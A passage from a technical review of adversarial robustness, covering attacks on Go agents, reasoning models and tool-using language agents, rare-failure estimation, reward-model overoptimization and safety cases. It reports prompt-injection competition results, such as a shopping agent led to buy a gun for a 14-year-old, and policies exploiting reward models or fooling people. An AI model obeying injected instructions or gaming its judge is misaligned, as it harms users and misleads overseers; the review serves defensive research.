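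Their attacks imitated human testers, who have to think of ways to mislead the target. The Go adversary, a far weaker player than KataGo, instead succeeded by training for a long time against a frozen copy of it. A wide gap in capability therefore offers less protection when the attacker can practise without limit.

### Does thinking for longer help?

*Reasoning models* are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can let them take more steps, much as KataGo can examine more positions. OpenAI researchers tested extra steps as a defence in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They gave the models o1-preview and o1-mini different amounts of thinking time without training them on the attacks.

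More thinking usually drove the attack success rate towards zero on tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic problems with hostile text in the prompt and questions about web pages with planted instructions. Extra thinking also improves ordinary performance, so this is the strongest evidence that a general gain in capability can bring robustness without special effort.

Human attackers were harder to stop, and they still succeeded when the model did more thinking. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. The average number of attempts per success roughly doubled, from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. When the researchers reused successful prompts from other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

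Zaremba and colleagues explain why thinking has limits as a defence. The model must distinguish its instructions from the material it reads. The rules must be clear, and the model must have learned them and be able to apply them to unusual cases. The experiments show that thinking helps the model apply the rules, but they do not address the other conditions. On requests that the rules did not clearly allow or forbid, an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. Many of the resulting answers may not have broken the rules, so these successes partly reflect unclear rules and scoring.

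More reasoning can make a model less safe. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that it also made smaller open models more robust, but that robustness consistently fell when attackers could see the intermediate steps. One plausible reason is that a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to write something harmful or secret.

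Thinking also did little against altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's results on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to mislead image models, changing each pixel by up to 16 grey levels. The share that OpenAI's model misclassified fell only from 46% at first to 39% at the highest level of thinking shown. Both figures overstate the effect of the attack because they include any errors the model would also have made on the original pictures.

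McDonald and colleagues hypothesize that extra computing at run time helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. They call this the *Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis* (RICH). A model that can't interpret an altered picture has little to reason from. To test the hypothesis, they compared three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent on the Attack-Bard pictures, with 30 possible answers per question.

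| Adversarial training | Original pictures, direct answer | Original pictures, with reasoning | Altered pictures, direct answer | Altered pictures, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| Light | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Heavy | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

Reasoning improved the undefended model's accuracy more on the original pictures than on the altered ones, so the accuracy gap between the two sets grew from 31.5 to 37.5 percentage points. The model with heavy defence training had no gap even without reasoning. Defence training therefore accounts for most of the difference in robustness between these models, although it lowered accuracy on the original pictures.

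The undefended model still gained 6.5 points from reasoning on the altered pictures, compared with 9.5 and 11 for the defended models, but these differences are uncertain because the test used only 200 pictures. Results from larger models support the hypothesis more strongly. Without adversarial training, a 90-billion-parameter model gained only 0.5 points from reasoning on altered pictures, and a 72-billion-parameter model gained 5.

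Because the Attack-Bard pictures were not computed against the three models in the table, McDonald and colleagues also attacked those models directly. They allowed changes of up to 64 grey levels and repeated a protective instruction up to five times as a simple way to use more computing. The number of steps before the attack succeeded rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the undefended model and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. Extra computing at run time and defence training seem to work best together, but neither made the models immune.

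### Agents that face human attackers

Language models increasingly act as agents that read emails, browse the web and use other software. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 leading models break their rules while using simulated tools. About 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks through outside material, such as documents, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in direct conversation.

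The organisers then tested 19 models on 4,700 of the successful attacks. Models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attempt per behaviour, and most approached 100% with ten attempts.

More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but the link was weak. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. Extra thinking helped Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all. These results suggest that capability is not the main cause of robustness. Differences in defence training could plausibly explain why similarly capable models differ in robustness, though the competition did not test this.

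A later competition focused on *indirect prompt injection*, in which attackers place instructions in material that an agent reads for its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

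That is a 17-fold difference. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 8 attempts at the higher rate and about 139 at the lower one. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer. The two models also differ in age, capability and defence training, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the gap.

Overall, 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. The similar rates don't show that robustness stayed the same, because the second competition used different tasks and only indirect attacks, which had been much more effective than other attacks in the first.

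### People can be fooled too

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that small changes computed to mislead neural networks also affect what people see. One could therefore object that all this evidence holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. But an effect on perception can be much weaker than the failures of networks, which may confidently label an elephant as a clock.

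Other evidence suggests that people and networks mostly respond differently to adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) examined earlier reports that people can guess the labels networks give to these images. Agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly across participants and images. It fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and answer options.

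Human fallibility also gives little support to the idea that greater capability removes exploits. Optical illusions show that even highly evolved intelligence has weaknesses, which is one of the arguments that Ren and colleagues list.

A fairer test is whether an agent makes errors that a person would avoid. Tseng and colleagues call an agent *human-robust* in a given environment if a person of ordinary skill would not consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result by taking over some of its decisions. An observer who knows everything may pick the moments when the person takes over, but the person must act without hindsight.

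The comparison is fair because the observer only has to choose well at the moment when the agent is about to go wrong. A person who played a whole game of Go in KataGo's place would do much worse, while one who already knew how the game ended would have an unfair advantage. None of the defended Go networks passed this test. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur would avoid the decisive mistakes virtually every time, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is lost.

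Image classifiers did better but also fell short. Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people pictures covered by increasingly visible patterned masks. The participants identified more than 93% correctly at every level, while even the best models got about 13% wrong with the strongest mask. ResNet50, a fairly small network, already struggled with the faintest mask, but training on masked pictures brought it close to human accuracy without making it any larger. The improvement did not carry over to masks in new colours.

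Language-model agents can fail in ways that most people would not. In one scenario of the 2025 competition, attackers got a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user it knew was 14. But people also fall for fraud, and Zou and colleagues did not test human assistants against the same attacks, so their results can't show how much more easily agents are misled overall.

### How the three claims hold up

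Greater capability has not removed exploits at the levels researchers have attacked so far, including superhuman play in Go. Perfect play in such games cannot be exploited, but most real tasks have no known perfect policy against which to measure progress.

Greater capability makes some exploits harder to find. Reasoning models resist many text attacks better when they think for longer, and weaker language models have trouble attacking stronger ones. But increasing size alone has had inconsistent effects on the robustness of text classifiers. Without adversarial training, neither larger size nor longer thinking has given models much protection against altered images.

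Nobody has shown that greater capability increases the resources needed for an attack faster than attackers' resources grow. For language models of a fixed size, the evidence favours attackers when both sides use more resources. This advantage shrinks as models get larger, but it is unclear whether that will continue, especially as attackers gain access to better models.

In two-player games, the computing power an attack requires also has an upper limit. Tseng and colleagues define an agent's *training-compute robustness* as the least computing power needed to train an opponent that beats it in a given share of games. For winning half the games, this can never exceed the computing power used to train the agent, because an attacker could repeat the same training and produce an equal. In Go, most successful attacks have used far less. A fair test of whether greater capability brings robustness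 by default would be to train new attackers against successive generations of a system, keep the defence work constant, and check whether the computing power attackers need rises as a fraction of the developer's.

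## What does a discovered failure say about how often an agent will fail?

A discovered failure shows that an agent can fail, but not how often it will. An attack may find a failure that would almost never happen in ordinary use. Ordinary tests may also miss a failure that will happen many times once the agent is widely used. Testers can use a search for failures to estimate how common they are, but the estimate stops being valid if an attacker, a competitor or a training algorithm starts searching for them.

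### Possible failures and frequent ones

If situation $x$ arises in a share $p(x)$ of episodes, and an agent fails in it with probability $f(x)$, its overall probability of failure is

$$\lambda = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

An attacker looks for a situation where $f(x)$ is high, regardless of $p(x)$. Suppose a robot always falls when it starts in one position, which occurs once in a billion episodes. That position adds $10^{-9}$ to $\lambda$. Another starting position occurs in one episode in ten, and the robot falls in 1% of those episodes. This position adds $10^{-3}$, a million times as much.

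Very rare failures still matter if an agent runs often enough. As Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously.

A failure often belongs to a group of similar ones. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) therefore treats the probability of a rare failure as the chance of entering a risky region times the chance of failing there. After finding one failure, testers can try to estimate both probabilities.

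One group of inputs sometimes accounts for most of an agent's failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave language models school maths problems in which a program varied the names and numbers. On one type of problem, about 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. A tester who found a single error on that type of problem could not tell from it alone whether they had found most of what was wrong with the model there or very little of it.

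### When every test succeeds

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ successes in a row, we set the chance of such a run, $(1-\lambda)^n$ for independent episodes, to 5%:

$$(1-\lambda)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent completes $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. This bound applies only to the mix of situations in the tests. Shi and colleagues' simulated walking robot never fell in 1,000 random trials, which puts the bound at about 0.3% for random pushes but gives no bound for deliberately chosen ones.

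Random testing becomes impractical when failure rates are very low. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the $3/n$ rule, the company would need about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that its cars have fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. That is more than Waymo's total driverless mileage up to June 2026.

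Uesato and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell roughly once in 110,000 episodes. A team that tested it for 10,000 episodes would have had a 91% chance of seeing no falls. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would have needed about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training.

### Searching for rare failures

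To find falls faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict from the humanoid's starting position whether it would fall. The finished agent fell too rarely to give enough examples, so they used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell more often. Their search drew a batch of ordinary starting positions, ran the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. Across five trained agents, the search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall.

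Unlike most of the attacks on observations, this search used only starting positions that could arise in normal use. But the number 33 measures how good the search is, not how often the humanoid falls. A better predictor would lower it without making the humanoid less reliable.

The method relies on the finished agent failing in much the same way as its earlier versions, so it could miss a weakness that appears late in training, such as the forgetting that Timbers and colleagues suspect in their copy of AlphaZero. A simpler search, which replayed the starting positions that had caused falls during training, took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one of the humanoid agents, which had learned to handle those positions but could still fall from others.

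### Turning a search into a failure rate

Testers can correct for the bias of such a search with *importance sampling*. They draw situations from a distribution $q$ that favours risky ones, then give each result a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the agent fails in test $i$ and 0 if it does not. If the search makes a situation 500 times as common as normal, each failure there counts for one five-hundredth as much. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly right:

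$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \lambda.$$

This works only if the search has some chance of trying every situation in which the agent can fail.

Suppose a robot starts in an awkward posture in one episode in 1,000, falls from it 10% of the time, and never falls otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.0001. Testers run 1,000 episodes and start half of them in the awkward posture, so they can expect about 50 falls. The raw failure rate of 5% is 500 times too high. But each fall has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, which gives

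$$\hat\lambda = \frac{50 \times 0.002}{1{,}000} = 0.0001.$$

The typical random error is about 14%. To get an equally precise estimate from ordinary episodes, the testers would need about 530,000 of them.

Suppose the robot also falls every time from a second posture, which arises once in 10,000 episodes and which the search treats as safe. The true failure rate is now 0.0002. About 95% of the time, a set of 1,000 tests will not include the second posture, and the estimate will be around 0.0001, half the true value. In most of the other cases, a single fall with a weight of about 2 will raise the estimate to roughly 0.0021, about ten times the true value. The estimates are still right on average, but almost every one is badly wrong, and the usual result looks normal.

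*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports a test with three separate failure regions. As the failures became rarer, a method that focused too closely on the regions it had already found missed the third and gave a clearly biased estimate.

Uesato and colleagues' results show how much harder it is to measure a failure rate than to find a failure. The table gives the number of episodes each task took. The last two columns are for estimates with a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate.

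| Agent | One failure, random tests | One failure, learned search | Failure rate, random tests | Failure rate, weighted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Simulated car | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |

For the humanoid, the search found a failure over 3,000 times faster than random testing, but it made estimating the failure rate only 34 times faster. The second speedup is smaller because an estimate has to cover every common way of failing, while the search can stop at the first failure it finds.

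### Newer estimates

In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the search controlled only the starting conditions. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) instead lets the sampling depend on the system's state as an episode unfolds. On four systems, this method gave more accurate estimates than random testing and earlier importance-sampling methods. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee about how close an estimate from a limited number of samples is to the true failure probability.

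Developers can also use a failure predictor to improve an agent. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated four-legged robot in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. The robot initially failed 3.58 times in 10,000, measured with importance weights. More training on random terrain lowered the failure rate to 3.57 at best. Training a specialist policy on risky terrain, and switching to it when the predicted risk was high, lowered the rate to 2.43. A better threshold for switching lowered it further to 1.47.

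Their test on a real robot arm shows that a few weighted trials can establish little. The estimated failure rate at picking up and placing a banana fell from 11.15% to 3.72%, based on 50 trials. Because the weights were so uneven, those trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Even 12 ordinary trials with no failures would leave an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate.

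Much of the recent work concerns language models, which assign a known probability to every output, so the weights are easy to compute. Yang and colleagues altered a model's parameters to make a chosen rare output more common, then used weights to estimate the output's original probability. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling. The estimates were still rough, with 95% falling within a factor of about 16 of the true probability when each used 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model.

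*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also makes failures more common, but then extrapolates back to the original model by assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. As a check, it computes a weighted estimate from the same tests. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so a large gap between them suggests that at least one is wrong.

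In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures across more queries than they tested. For each test query, they measured the probability that the model would do something harmful, even if it usually refused. They extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to the riskiest one in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it does not cover attackers who learn from their failures.

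### What an attack reveals about a policy

Developers often have an attack result but no estimate of the failure rate. How much they can learn from it depends on how often the attack would succeed against dependable policies, meaning those that rarely fail in ordinary use. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{undependable} \mid \text{broken})}{P(\text{dependable} \mid \text{broken})} = \frac{P(\text{undependable})}{P(\text{dependable})} \times \frac{P(\text{broken} \mid \text{undependable})}{P(\text{broken} \mid \text{dependable})}.$$

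The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which was 1.09 in the earlier example of attacks and camera shifts. If a strong attack broke 99% of undependable policies and 95% of dependable ones, its success would raise the probability that a policy is undependable from 50% to only 51%.

Surviving the attack would be much better evidence than failing. With the same numbers, 5% of dependable policies survive and 1% of undependable ones do, so survival favours dependability by five to one and raises its probability from 50% to 83%. But this applies only if the attack is strong and its designers adapted it to the policy. If a weak attack breaks 30% of undependable policies and 20% of dependable ones, survival favours dependability by a ratio of only $0.8/0.7 \approx 1.14$.

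Nobody has measured these percentages for real policies. The research organisation FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that, to its knowledge, no machine-learning system solving a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. If that is right, attacks may defeat more than 95% of dependable policies. The value of survival as evidence is uncertain because it depends on the ratio of two small survival rates. If 2% of dependable policies survived instead of 5%, the ratio would fall from five to two.

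Restricting the attack can make its success more informative. Suppose a short search among ordinary starting positions finds a failure in 90% of unreliable policies and 30% of reliable ones. Success is then three times as likely with an unreliable policy, so it is evidence of unreliability. A failure that testers find quickly in ordinary situations is therefore more worrying than one that requires a computed pattern of pixels.

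### When someone is looking for the failure

All these estimates treat $p(x)$ as fixed. An attacker changes it by bringing about the situations in which the agent fails. If attackers take part in a share $a$ of episodes and succeed with probability $s$, the failure rate becomes

$$\lambda' = (1-a)\,\lambda + a\,s.$$

An agent that fails once in a million ordinary episodes will fail about 900 times in a million if attackers appear in one episode in 1,000 and succeed 90% of the time. Attackers can raise the failure rate by creating situations the agent would otherwise seldom meet. Large rings of stones, for example, are rare in KataGo's self-play but common in games against someone who knows the cyclic attack.

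A competitor can have the same effect without intending any harm. Any rival that learns from its own results, such as a trading program, may return to situations in which the agent loses, because it profits from them.

### Planners that exploit their own predictions

An agent can also find its own failures. Some world-model agents choose the plan with the best predicted result, which may be a good plan or one whose result the model has predicted wrongly.

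Suppose the model wrongly predicts an excellent result for one bad plan in 10,000. A person who tried ten random plans would almost never see the mistake. A planner that examined 9,000 random plans would have a 59% chance of finding at least one such plan, and if it did, it would tend to choose that plan.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied real planners of this kind. A standard one samples 300 plans, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new plans similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. They ran its current plan in the simulator after every round. On a task that involved moving through a door between two rooms, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted results kept improving. By round 30, the planner had replaced a working plan with a failing one on 64 of the 122 problems it had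 solved at some point.

Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven no longer solved 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved before, and the other six lost at most 8%. The model's own predictions could not be used to identify the bad plans. On the door task, using the predicted result to tell failed plans from successful ones was hardly better than guessing.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a related result. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. When the set of possible policies is large enough, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them correctly or rates them all the same. This result too shows only that such a pair exists, not that a particular planner will find one or how much harm the mistake would do.

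### Training against a learned judge

The same thing can happen during training. To train a language model on human preferences, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, because asking people to judge every answer would cost too much. This pushes the language model toward any answer that the reward model overrates.

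Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the *gold* score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised answers against the smaller models. In every case the gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising.

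One way to optimise is *best-of-n*: generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when choosing from about 147 answers and falls to 0.66 when choosing from 60,000. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

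For reinforcement learning, the formula is $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length after the extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, but larger policies did not exploit a reward model more than smaller ones did.

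FAR.AI describes this relationship as inherently adversarial, even if the system in training doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The attacker can be a simple training algorithm that moves towards whatever scores well. FAR.AI rates the risk as highest when a learned judge supplies the training signal, and lower when developers use it only to check the finished system. But developers are unlikely to abandon an expensive system because it fails one check. If they keep adjusting its training until it passes, they are also optimising against the check, and a pass becomes weaker evidence.

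### Limiting the search or improving the judge

The simplest remedy is to optimise less, either by stopping early or by penalising a policy for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Developers also need an independent measure of success to know when to stop, because the score they are optimising keeps rising.

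Planners can look less far ahead to limit how much they exploit errors in their models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" within which the damage from exploitation stays below a chosen limit. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a planner that looks only a short way ahead and replans after every step. On a task that required swinging a simulated two-link arm upright, the planner's predicted and actual returns stayed close, which suggests that it was not exploiting its model. This was only one task, and replanning does not always solve the problem. Tian and colleagues tested a planner on moving a cube with a robot arm. It succeeded 70% of the time with replanning, and 81% when they also added a check on its plans.

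That check uses a small network to infer which actions would have produced the predicted states. If those actions don't match the planned ones, the planner lowers the plan's score. On the door task, the check raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, compared with the 56% that the planner could have reached by stopping at the best moment. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

For reward models, the usual remedy is to collect new human judgements on the policy's latest answers and retrain. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, should raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. A second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, a third $0.41\,\beta d$ and a fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. The calculation assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

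Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, again with a large reward model in place of people. Exploitation tended to decrease over four rounds, and retraining worked best when each new reward model was trained on all the judgements collected so far. With most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and every method left a small amount of exploitation after the fourth. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so a more capable one might find weaknesses this one could not.

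Retraining also depends on people noticing the problem. FAR.AI warns that a system may exploit its reward model faster than people can correct it, or may learn to fool the people. Training by imitation puts less pressure on a judge, because the system only has to match human examples, but FAR.AI says it achieves little more than human performance. FAR.AI is most hopeful about training methods that would still work when the judge has weaknesses, an approach it considered neglected in 2023.

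## What can attack results contribute to a safety case?

A successful attack can refute a claim that a controller behaves correctly for every input within a stated range, but not, by itself, a claim that the controller rarely fails in ordinary use. A failed attack gives either claim only weak support, so developers who need stronger evidence have to rely on mathematical bounds, backup systems or measured failure rates.

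### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, such as "this vehicle is safe enough to carry goods in this warehouse". Its writers break that claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test report, a proof or an operating record. They also give an argument for why the evidence supports the narrower claims and why those claims together support the top-level one.

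A *defeater* is a reason to doubt part of this structure. It may show that a claim is false, that evidence is unreliable, or that a claim doesn't follow from the evidence. Reviewers look for defeaters, and the authors have to answer each one or weaken the claim.

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues worked through most of these steps for a simulated delivery vehicle trained to drive by reinforcement learning. A verification team tested it in 500 random arrangements of obstacle, goal and unsafe zones, and in 250 where it started close to the obstacle.

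| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle met all three requirements in the random trials but failed two of them near the obstacle. The failures disprove the claim that the vehicle meets its requirements wherever it starts, but not the claim that it meets them over random starts, because random starts already include those near the obstacle at their normal frequency.

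The example has other defeaters that can be found without an attack. An average of 15.5 time steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20. With 500 trials, the margin of error on the 60.8% success rate is about four percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The formulas for the team's model-checking software also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably just a slip in the paper, but in a real safety case such a mistake could make a proof worthless.

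### Which claims does a successful attack refute?

Take an invented warehouse vehicle with a learned braking controller. It drives at up to 2 metres per second. Twenty times a second, it measures its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a neural network decides whether to brake. The brakes take $\tau = 0.1$ seconds to act and then slow the vehicle by $b = 2$ metres per second, each second. From full speed $v$, the vehicle stops within

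$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 \text{ metres}.$$

To leave a margin, the designers require the controller to brake at full speed whenever an obstacle is within 1.5 metres.

The perturbation budget should come from the sensors' specifications. If the distance sensor is accurate to 3 centimetres and the speed sensor to 0.05 metres per second, the budget needs a separate $\epsilon$ for each input. If the network receives distances in units of 10 metres, the distance budget is 0.003. A budget of 0.05, which is common in attacks on simulated robots, would allow a distance error of half a metre, so an attack of that size would be irrelevant to a claim about specified sensor error.

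Researchers often choose budgets for other reasons. For each simulated robot, Xiong and colleagues started with a budget of 0.001 and raised it until random tests found a failure in every policy. This is a reasonable way to compare policies when no specification exists, but it doesn't show how inaccurate a real sensor would be.

A specification may not be a hard limit either. If "3 centimetres" means three standard deviations of normally distributed noise, 0.27% of readings fall outside it. At 20 readings a second, that is about one every 18 seconds. A guarantee for errors up to 3 centimetres doesn't cover those readings or a glass door that the sensor misses.

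Now suppose an attacker finds that the network does not brake for an obstacle 1.40 metres away when the sensors report a distance of 1.42 metres and a speed of 1.97 metres per second. Both sensor errors are within the specification.

| Claim | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|
| The controller brakes correctly for every reading within sensor error | Refuted |
| No series of readings within sensor error leads to a collision | Weakened, but not refuted without a series that ends in a collision |
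| The vehicle has less than one collision per 10,000 hours in this warehouse | Unaffected if the evidence is operating hours |
| The vehicle stays this safe when someone tampers with its readings | Seriously weakened |
| A separate bumper switch cuts the motor on contact | Unaffected |

If the vehicle misses one reading, it travels 10 centimetres further before the next. If it brakes then, it stops 10 centimetres short of the obstacle. It hits the obstacle only after missing three readings in a row, so an attacker would have to find a suitable error for each of the three. Random sensor noise might almost never produce such a sequence.

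About 30,000 hours of driving without a collision would support the claim about collisions per hour with 95% confidence, as long as future use resembles those hours. The attack does not change that record. But if the safety case instead relies on the premise that the controller is right for every possible reading, the attack refutes that premise. Collisions may still be rare, but the safety case then needs other evidence that they are.

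### What is a failed attack worth?

When an attack fails, the controller may be robust or the attack may be poor. Random changes never made Xiong and colleagues' simulated helicopter break its safety limits, but a directed search succeeded in 0.26% of cases. For one version of the running robot HalfCheetah, random changes succeeded in 0.9% of cases and the directed search in 14.5%. In Go, newly trained attackers beat defences that had held against earlier attackers.

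Repeating an attack from different starting points helps if the method can find the weakness. If each run has a 20% chance of finding an existing failure, the chance that 20 independent runs all miss it is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%. But if the method cannot find that kind of failure, a thousand runs will miss it too. Testers therefore learn more from using several different methods than from running one method many more times.

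Testers should use adaptive attacks on the final system, with its filters and monitors in place. They should also report how much computing power they used, so that the safety case can include a narrower claim that the evidence supports. For example, the claim could be that testers with a copy of the controller and 500 GPU-days found no failure within the specified sensor error. Reviewers can then compare that effort with the effort a real attacker might make.

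A failed attack is more convincing when independent testers run it, because the developers cannot prepare the system for their tests. Imrie and colleagues recommend a process in which a separate team writes the verification plan and the developers do not see it while they build the system. If the system fails and the developers try again, the team needs new tests, because the developers now know something about the old ones.

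### Bounds that cover every change

A search can miss a failure, but a *certified bound* covers every change within the budget. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such bounds for learned policies. Their agent uses a DQN network. For an observation $\hat s$ and an action $a$, they calculate a number $Q_L$ that the network's estimate of the action's value cannot fall below at any state within the sensor error. The agent then takes the action with the highest guaranteed value:

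$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q_L(\hat s, a), \qquad Q_L(\hat s, a) \le \min_{|s_i - \hat s_i| \le \epsilon_i} Q(s, a).$$

Suppose the braking network assigns a value of 0.8 to driving on and 0.7 to braking. An ordinary agent would drive on. But if the guaranteed values are 0.2 for driving on and 0.6 for braking, the cautious agent would brake.

The method finds $Q_L$ by passing a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. Each hidden unit computes a number $z$ and outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When the range of $z$ includes zero, the method encloses the output between two straight lines. For example, if $z$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the output lies between $0.5z$ and $0.5(z+0.1)$.

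Calculating with these lines is fast but gives loose bounds. If a network subtracts the output of one such unit from that of an identical unit, the difference is always 0, but the lines guarantee only that it is at least −0.05. In a large network, such gaps can accumulate until the bound is useless.

Lütjens and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to avoid a moving obstacle. The network was tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Computing the bounds took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 1 for an ordinary pass through the network. The agent had fewer collisions under both noise and attack. But when $\epsilon$ was above about 0.1, the agent ran away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues think the network's estimates were inaccurate for states it had rarely seen in training. They add that even an agent with perfect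 estimates might freeze if every action could lead to a collision.

The main weakness of this bound in a safety case is that it applies to the network's own estimate. A network may wrongly rate driving into a glass door at 0.9 and still have a certificate that the estimate never falls below 0.8. The certificate is evidence about collisions only if the developers can also show that the estimates are right.

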